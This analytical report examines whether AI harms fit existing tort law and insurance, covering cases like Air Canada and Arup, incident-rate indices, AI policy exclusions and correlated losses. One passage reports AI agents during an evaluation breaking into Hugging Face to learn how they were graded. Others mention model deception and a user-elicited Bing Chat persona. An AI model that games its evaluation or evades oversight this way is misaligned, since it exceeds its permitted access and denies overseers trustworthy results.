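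Suppose an AI system misses a tumour and the patient, who had a $500,000 life insurance policy, dies. Life insurance meets Berliner's criteria about as well as anything does, since insurers have long records of deaths, most deaths are independent, and the policy fixes the payout in advance. But the patient may have chosen $500,000 because it would pay off the mortgage, so the sum doesn't measure what the life was worth. Berliner says such a payment is meant to keep the family secure "at least economically". It can't undo the death, so a regulator may be right to require precautions that cost far more than the payout they would save.

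## The argument that most AI harms are ordinary, insurable losses

The sceptical argument starts from the harms that AI has already caused and concludes that existing institutions can deal with most of those to come. In its strongest form it has five premises:

- Recorded AI harms are separate events, each with its own victims and cause.
- They fit legal claims that courts already know and types of insurance that companies already buy.
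- Harm per use is falling, as the technology improves and people learn where it works.
- Organisations adopt AI slowly, which gives courts, insurers and regulators time to adapt.
- Catastrophe remains conjecture, and so is a poor basis for rules that bind everyone.

If all five are true, a government can leave AI largely to the courts and the insurance market, and change the rules when claims reveal a new problem.

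### Who makes the argument

The premises come from different writers. Narayanan and Kapoor supply the premises that adoption will be slow and that catastrophe is conjecture. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also argue that ordinary incentives can make a dangerous industry safer, because companies neglect safety when other people bear the cost and stop when inspections, licences or liability shift the cost back to them. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. The fourth company, Tesla, had not yet clearly suffered commercially for its approach. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but losing a licence could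 plausibly cause a company to fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect all of AI's harms to be small or local. They warn that it may increase inequality, destroy many jobs in particular occupations and help authoritarian governments, and they consider these dangers more important than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. No insurer could cover a country against a loss of social trust. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

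The case for relying on courts comes mainly from lawyers and free-market writers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, warns that hasty rules for a new technology may do more damage than the technology itself, and prefers general-purpose law such as contract and tort (the law that compensates people for wrongful harm). City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) likewise calls the traditional tort system well equipped to handle AI's problems. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wants regulators to treat "algorithmic innovations as innocent until proven guilty" and to act on evidence of actual harm. Courts have the advantage of deciding after the harm, when the facts are available, whereas a legislature has to guess which uses of AI will turn out to be dangerous.

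The view that AI harms fit existing law has some support outside the sceptical camp. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should develop negligence law step by step to deal with foundation models. According to a summary in The ALI Adviser, negligence is flexible enough to cover a developer that uses a dangerous model internally, guards its weights badly or releases them to the public. But Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone is inadequate.

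### Four documented losses

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal treated the answer as negligent misrepresentation, a long-established legal claim, and the airline lost CAD 812.

Arup lost $25 million in 2024 when criminals used deepfakes to imitate its executives on a video call with an employee. The deepfakes made the deception more convincing, but the crime was ordinary fraud against one company, and the amount was clear from its bank records.

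Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for defamation. According to Trout and colleagues, the company says that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. CSIS's list of AI losses includes the suit as a $110 million claim. Google has had setbacks in similar disputes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, which means only that the case can continue. A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging that ruling.

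The most serious cases involve deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he died in February 2024, and had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices among her claims. She blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards. In March 2026 a family sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and by May OpenAI was facing its eighth wrongful-death suit. Trout and colleagues think each such case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the victims were young.

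A smaller chatbot maker might not have enough money to pay a court judgment. A family that won its case would then depend on the company's insurance, on another defendant or on a share of whatever assets were left.

| Case | Harm | Main legal claim | Type of insurance it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | CAD 812 awarded | Negligent misrepresentation | Professional liability |
| Arup | $25 million stolen | Fraud | Crime |
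| Wolf River and Google | $110 million claimed | Defamation | Media liability |
| Garcia and Character.AI | One death | Negligence, product liability | Product liability |

The matches in the last column are rough and don't mean that any insurer paid. Still, none of these losses required a new kind of legal claim, which is good evidence for the sceptics.

The cases are less clearly separate from one another. Wolf River, Starbuck and the German claimant are unconnected victims, but Google and its insurers face multiple claims about false statements by Google's AI. The death suits against OpenAI also all concern its chatbot. If a court found a shared design feature defective, lawyers for other families would rely on the finding, and separate claims could accumulate as they did with asbestos.

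### When a legal claim exists but nobody can use it

A victim needs proof that AI caused the harm as well as a suitable legal category. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systems that pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. Misuse clearly counts as intentional wrongdoing or negligence, but for accidents, establishing whether AI was the cause can be extremely hard. Lior finds that most legal scholars writing on AI liability have avoided this problem.

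Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the failure, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute whether social media feeds cause the harms blamed on them, so the companies have felt much less pressure to make the feeds safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A faulty braking system would resemble transport. A chatbot that gradually worsens a user's depression is closer to social media, and plaintiffs in the wrongful-death suits over chatbots will have to deal with the difficulty of proving the cause.

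Procedure can also block a valid claim. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of the courts, and that the requirements for class actions make small, scattered harms very hard to combine. Suppose a company's billing agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each. The total is $5 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $5, and the terms of service may rule out a joint claim. The loss is as ordinary as any in the table, but it might never reach a court or an insurer, and sceptics who rely on claims to reveal new problems would then miss it.

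### Counting lawsuits and incidents

Lawsuits over generative AI are increasing quickly, though the number evidently depends on what one counts as an AI lawsuit. CSIS, citing data from the specialist insurer Testudo Global, reports that the cumulative number in the United States grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, including 137 percent in the final year. Trout and colleagues report about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. But they found only 173 suits from 2023 through 2025 in George Washington University's database of AI litigation, after removing duplicates and keeping only cases about generative or frontier AI.

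Even 800 suits a year is a small number compared with the 730,000 people who had filed asbestos claims in the United States by 2002. That comparison favours the sceptics, although asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure. A count of suits also includes allegations that will fail and leaves out people who never sue.

Volunteers compile the AI Incident Database, the best-known public list of AI failures, largely from news reports. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, an incident therefore has to interest a journalist before it can appear, so greater public attention to AI can raise the count even if failures are no more common. The count can also be too low, because failures attract less coverage as they become routine and companies have reason to hide their own. Trout and colleagues suspect that this underreporting is by far the larger effect.

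These biases favour different sides. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a wrong invoice, so the database probably understates how ordinary most failures are. It probably also misses some expensive failures inside companies, which would matter more to an insurer than a thousand wrong invoices.

### Harm per use

AI incidents could increase even as AI becomes safer, if people are using it much more. Safety researchers account for this kind of growth in American road deaths by dividing them by the distance people drive. Trout and colleagues looked for an equivalent for AI, but nobody measures AI harm and AI use in units that allow a true rate. They instead built an index of each, covering 2023 to 2025, and compared how fast the two grew.

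The incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database;
- OpenAI's figures for content moderation, complaints and reports of child abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material;
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI.

The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data exist, so the indices measure growth rather than absolute amounts.

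By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. That is growth of roughly 100 percent a year for incidents and 350 percent a year for usage. The ratio between them fell to

3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20,

a drop of about 80 percent in two years.

When Trout and colleagues removed one series at a time, the ratio still fell every time, ending at 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level. They also removed series two at a time, and across all 45 versions they tried, the ratio fell in 44. The exception relied only on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which contain very little data for 2023.

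The size of the fall is much less certain. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical test, and the incident index counts allegations and misuse that a company prevented as well as actual harms. If Anthropic improves its detection and bans more accounts, the index rises even though users may be safer. The usage figures mostly describe consumers, but the insurers who might use the result care more about businesses and their AI agents. Trout and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call their conclusion "directional but not definitive".

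One of their comparisons uses data from a single company and gives a much weaker result. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Still, the result suggests that the 80 percent figure depends heavily on comparing news reports and lawsuits with business spending, which grew 25-fold.

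A lower rate also doesn't mean less total harm, since the incident index almost quadrupled. The rate matters most to an insurer pricing coverage for one firm's AI agent, but courts and governments have to deal with the total.

Neither index measures how costly the incidents were. Suppose a million uses of AI once led to 1,000 incidents that cost $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. Incidents then fall by 80 percent, to 200 for the same number of uses, but one of them costs $50 million. The total rises to about $52 million. The cost per use has risen more than fivefold, even though the technology has become more reliable by Trout and colleagues' measure.

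Some evidence suggests that the worst cases are becoming more expensive. Trout and colleagues contrast Air Canada's invented refund policy with the Wolf River suit and the wrongful-death cases that followed. They attribute the change to people giving AI more consequential work, and cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. The evidence is thin, because the average loss can't be inferred from a few prominent lawsuits and most of the large sums are still only claims. Still, because the worst losses may be growing, a falling incident rate, even if real, can't establish that AI losses are becoming easier to insure.

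### Whether slow adoption still leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to rely on it. Each step takes time, and the last can take decades. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before electricity did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

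They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, since organisations there need evidence that a system works. One of their examples suggests that this protection is imperfect. Epic, a medical software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that performed well in the company's own tests. Hospitals adopted it before anyone discovered that, in use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

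Business spending on frontier AI has since grown quickly, rising by more than 300 percent in 2025 according to Trout and colleagues, who expected it to accelerate in 2026. Sceptics can reply that buying a tool is different from reorganising a company around it, and they can still find some support in the wider economy. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their view of AI's dangers, agrees with them about jobs. Economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 post by How to Think About Technology, describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

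But slow adoption limits only the harms that depend on adoption. A criminal can use a model to break into computers without waiting for factories or hospitals to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Another gap became clear in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. No customer had adopted these agents, so the pace of adoption was irrelevant. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated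 how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They still hold their wider view. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so society was warned and reacted strongly. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. A break-in at one identifiable company suits that approach quite well, since it has a victim, a defendant and a cost, but it does not fit the assumption that harm will arrive only as fast as businesses adopt the technology.

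Adaptation also has to keep up with the models. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. Businesses are adapting more slowly. In a survey Trout and colleagues cite, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

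In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the whole framework holds only until there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly transform the economy.

### Catastrophe as conjecture

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved it. They also consider the risk of catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intent speculative.

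Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such a catastrophe because organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would not get a more responsible job. This reasoning depends on a system behaving in much the same way when the stakes rise, but a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly with the help of AI.

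The loss record is little help in deciding who is right. Suppose AI has a constant chance *p* each year of causing a societal-scale catastrophe. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Frontier AI has been in wide public use for about four years. Even if *p* were 53 percent, four years would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty, so by the usual 5 percent standard the record rules out only values of *p* above 53 percent. Ruling out values above one in a thousand by the same standard would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The real chance will probably change as the technology does, which makes the past an even poorer guide.

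Four years without a catastrophe don't support the view that one is likely either, because we would expect the same record if the risk were zero. Astronomers could resolve their uncertainty about YR4 by measuring its orbit, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

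## What insurers cover, exclude and cannot yet price

If most AI harms are ordinary losses, insurers should be willing to cover them at a price customers will pay. In 2025 and 2026, some insurers began selling policies that expressly cover AI, while others obtained permission to exclude AI from policies that businesses already hold. A few, including AXA, did both.

### A map of the market

Leung and colleagues produced the broadest survey of what insurers offer, a grid that compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance items. The threats include invented answers, leaked data and deepfake fraud. Fourteen of the insurance items are products or add-ons that explicitly cover AI, six are older types of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 cells from public material, mainly insurers' product pages, regulatory filings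 and the trade press, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Insurers' public position on the threat | Cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent, so cover depends on disputed wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The 52.7 percent is an upper bound on the cover that insurers visibly offer. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, but they did not read the contracts, which may contain conditions that the advertising leaves out. Leung and colleagues expect that requiring evidence from the contract itself would leave substantially fewer cells in the first row.

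The share of exclusions, by contrast, is probably too low. The coders marked only three threats as excluded by the standard forms that many American insurers can adopt, because they counted only threats that the published wording directly captures. Leung and colleagues warn that the forms could exclude much more in practice.

The percentages also give every cell the same weight, whether it belongs to a start-up's new product or to a type of policy that every large insurer sells. Four products, from the specialist firms AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 cells with claimed cover. The grid therefore doesn't show what share of businesses have AI cover, or what share of losses insurers would pay. It does show that several insurers publicly offer to cover the sort of failure that sceptics have in mind, such as invented answers, which eight products claim to cover.

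The threats insurers offer to cover correspond only weakly to the ones that occur most often. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers claimed to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world diverges from a model's training data, in seven products, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Part of the mismatch may come from the incident records, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

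Public records are also a poor guide to the risks of the businesses that would buy most of this insurance. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI rarely appear. That could mean their losses are rare, or that they settle claims quietly. Insurers' claims data would be better evidence, but none of the AI products in the grid has a published claims history.

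### What a business can buy

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs a promise that the seller of an AI system makes to its customers. According to CSIS, the parties agree on a threshold for a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse.

Suppose a company sells software that reads invoices and guarantees that it will misread no more than 2 in 100. If a customer's error rate turns out to be 5 in 100, the seller owes the customer the agreed compensation and Munich Re bears the cost. The parties need to measure the error rate, but they don't need to establish why the software failed or whether anyone was negligent. Munich Re charges more as customers use the system more, and it limits what it will pay under each guarantee. The method suits tasks with a right answer that someone can check. Such a guarantee would be hard to write for a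 companion chatbot, because there is no agreed error rate for a conversation.

Liability policies cover a wider range of failures. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers invented answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million but first requires customers to be certified against its own safety standard, and outside testers return every quarter. Testudo's policy, on sale since January 2026, covers businesses sued over their use of generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that separate AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

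Other insurers have added AI to existing policies. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, QBE will cover fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. AXA XL's add-on, introduced in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that this excludes the customers most likely to need the cover. An insurer can inspect a model its customer controls far more easily than one the customer rents.

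These limits would be high enough for many of the losses in the sceptics' case. A $25 million policy could have absorbed a loss the size of Arup's if it covered fraud. AIUC's highest limit would probably be enough for one or two wrongful-death settlements, but it is less than half of the $110 million that Wolf River Electric is claiming from Google.

### Cover that nobody priced

Most businesses don't have a separate AI policy. They rely on general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and some other harms to outsiders, or on professional, cyber and crime policies. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so any coverage they provide for it is called silent coverage. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks. In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues classed more than 90 percent of insurers'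 exposure to AI agents as silent. AIUC, which led that report, stands to gain customers if businesses stop trusting their older policies, but Lockton Re's account is consistent with its finding.

Silent coverage supports the sceptics' case in one respect. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law whom CSIS cites, observe that existing policies are already paying some AI claims. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, Chubb's guide for corporate customers, similarly advises treating AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils". If a chatbot leaks personal data, for instance, the leak is still a privacy incident, which insurers have covered for years.

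But a business with silent coverage may not learn what its policy covers until it makes a claim. After a deepfake theft like the one at Arup, a special add-on might pay for the investigation, but whether the firm recovers the stolen money would depend on how its crime policy describes fraudulent instructions. Similarly, some cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user", and if that word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own.

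In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media products. The case did not concern generative AI, but the suits over chatbots also allege negligent design, so chatbot makers could have to pay for their own defense too.

### Taking AI out of older policies

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts for the industry. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out their scope:

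- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which includes any trained machine-based system "with the ability to create content or responses". The main exclusion applies to any harm "arising out of" such a system. If a manufacturer uses a chatbot to draft the instructions for a heater and a customer is burned because nobody noticed a mistake, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay, even though badly written instructions are a familiar cause of product claims.

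W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, wrote an even broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws and demands that the company investigate AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog. CSIS argues that a plaintiff could deprive a defendant of its insurance merely by mentioning AI in a complaint. No leading case has yet established how courts will read these clauses.

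State regulators have rejected few of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of them. Applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers and Chubb, although Chubb tells customers in its own guide that AI mostly amplifies risks already insured. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), published by a trade association of insurance agents, describes a separate analysis of filings from January to late April, which found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent. The two counts may have used different sets of filings, and many of the remaining requests in the second were presumably still awaiting a decision. Regulators objected mainly to wording that was too broad or did not define generative AI.

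Insurers often file exclusion forms to keep their options open and then apply them only to some customers, so an approved exclusion is not necessarily in use. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions in the filing data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer has exhausted its main policy. Insurers therefore seem especially keen to avoid the largest losses, while many small losses may remain covered by older policies for some time.

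By December 2026 the exclusions were still optional, and nobody had published a count of the policies that contained them. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) nevertheless concludes that silent coverage is ending and expects a new round of disputes over what the exclusions mean. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting forms for AI agents, so more exclusions may follow.

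### The developers' own cover

Frontier AI developers have trouble getting enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, five times as much. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies and OpenAI's policy may not cover copyright claims. Still, it indicates that one lawsuit over an ordinary legal wrong can cost far more than the cover a leading developer has managed to buy. Large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage, but Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

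Both developers have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can buy reinsurance and helps its owner set money aside, but the owner still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that smaller developers may be unable to afford a captive, which could leave them exposed or paying very high premiums.

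Developers also limit their losses through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. If a firm pays $60,000 a year and a fault in the model costs it $2 million, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Anthropic and other providers offer comparable terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property, promising to protect business customers against certain claims, but they make no such promise for injuries, defamation, discrimination or the actions of an AI agent.

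The cap binds only the customer who signed the contract, so an injured outsider may still be able to sue the developer. A large customer might negotiate better terms, although CSIS finds that even large deployers accept clauses from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. A small company usually has to accept the standard contract. If its insurer also adds CG 40 47 to its general liability policy, the company could have to pay for a fault that it neither caused nor could have detected. The sceptics' claim that ordinary incentives will make AI safer weakens as such contracts move more of the cost away from developers.

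### Hard to insure, or merely new?

One explanation for the retreat is that AI is inherently hard to insure. CSIS emphasises that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, a weakness that the test based on Berliner's criteria also identified. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on AI use. The models can be equally opaque. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access to their strongest models and public tests had become too easy to tell models apart.

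CSIS has some stake in this diagnosis because the nonprofit Fathom paid for its report. Fathom promotes licensed organisations that would verify AI systems, which is one of the remedies the report recommends. Many of the report's market figures come from press coverage. But the low limits on specialist policies are public and consistent with the diagnosis.

The other explanation is that insurers are treating AI as they once treated computer crime. They sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and very low limits. Over the next two decades they removed digital losses from general policies and built a separate market. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies including Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax, gave them the claims data they needed to set prices. American cyber insurance premiums then grew to several billion dollars a year. Lam's explanation of Verisk's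 exclusions fits this history, since he argues that an insurer that can't exclude a risk might refuse to cover the customer at all.

Trout, whose employer AIUC sells AI insurance, says it is "trivially true" that any new risk lacks data. He points out that insurers can test an AI system cheaply before they cover it, which they could not do with a nuclear plant, and that they already know what a copyright suit costs. Cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers long relied on rough indicators such as a customer's size and industry. Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber market did, and think that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

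In the first months of 2026, insurers filed exclusions for war, human trafficking and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as well as for AI. Exclusions made up 38 percent of all the forms in the filing data. An insurer that files an AI exclusion may therefore be acting from general caution, without having concluded that AI is uninsurable.

The cyber insurance precedent is less reassuring about timing, because that market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS notes that a similar delay would put a full AI market in the mid-2040s, long after businesses have come to depend on the technology. AI insurance is developing faster so far, with exclusions and specialist policies appearing within about a year of each other. But AI is also changing quickly, which, as Trout accepts, makes past claims data less useful.

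The CrowdStrike outage affected thousands of companies through one faulty update. CSIS discusses the outage, but it also argues that cyber losses were easier to pool than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software, which overstates the difference. Cyber insurers have stayed profitable despite some shared risk. But no product in Leung and colleagues' grid covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one foundation model fails, and Trout concedes that insurers have no appetite for insuring AI catastrophes.

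The two explanations suit different sizes of loss. For separate failures costing up to tens of millions of dollars, the cyber comparison is the better guide, because insurers already sell cover and more claims should help them improve their prices. This supports the sceptics only up to a point, because insurers may still be charging too little, and they underestimated their asbestos losses for decades. For losses in the billions, the coverage limits available in 2026 are too low to support the claim that private insurers can cope, and the history of cyber insurance gives no assurance that those limits will rise far enough.

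Leung and colleagues propose a way to tell where the market is heading. If specialist insurers raise their coverage limits over the next year or two while exclusions spread through older policies, AI is following the path of cyber insurance. If those insurers withdraw after their first serious claims, they were less able to price AI risk than their early products suggested.

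## Correlated failures: one fault, many losses at once

AI insurers keep their policy limits low partly because of accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes claims on many policies at once. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Each loss could have a known victim and a modest cost, like those in the sceptics' case, but together they could still bankrupt the insurer.

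### How losses accumulate

Trout and colleagues describe three forms of accumulation risk. One is a single point of failure, something that many businesses depend on, such as a model, a cloud company or a popular application. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A flaw discovered in Salesforce's Agentforce affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked customer data. A model can also become unavailable without failing, because its developer retires it or a government intervenes. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

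A shared trigger can cause losses at businesses with no common supplier. For example, one malicious instruction might work on every developer's models, or a court might widen the liability of everyone who uses AI. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse.

Losses can also come from many systems interacting, even when each works as designed. Trading programs that react to one another's sales can crash a market. In a milder case in early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an evil persona and posted the results online. Bing Chat then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such interactions full-time. As of July 2026, they knew of no major loss from a weakness common to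 all models and no catastrophic loss from interacting agents.

### The arithmetic of correlation

Consider again the pool of 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects $100 million of claims a year. Correlation leaves that average unchanged but widens the gap between good and bad years. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if both firms always suffer together. The standard deviation of the number of claims is then

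√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)).

If *r* is 0, this comes to about 10 claims, or $10 million. If *r* is only 0.01, it comes to

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 100.99) ≈ 100 claims,

or $100 million. Such a weak correlation matters because 10,000 firms form almost 50 million pairs.

Dividing *n* by the last bracket gives the number of independent policies that would spread the risk equally well. Here it is 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99. Adding more policies hardly helps. With a million firms at the same correlation, the standard deviation would still be about 99.5 percent of expected claims, compared with 1 percent if the losses were independent.

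At the extreme, all 10,000 firms use one provider, and a fault at that provider causes every loss. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

An insurer can't tell from the correlation alone how bad a year can get. Suppose every firm in one pool has a 2 percent chance of loss in half of all years and no chance in the rest. A bad year then costs about $200 million. In a second pool, losses are independent in almost every year, but once in 10,000 years a single fault hits all 10,000 firms and costs $10 billion. Both pools have average claims of $100 million and a correlation of about 0.01. The insurer would need very different amounts of capital to survive the worst year in each, so it has to know what connects its customers.

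### How concentrated the market is

More than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 55 percent of what businesses spend to build models into their own software, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Their combined share was 95 percent, up from 88 percent a year earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic. Its report draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to the Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

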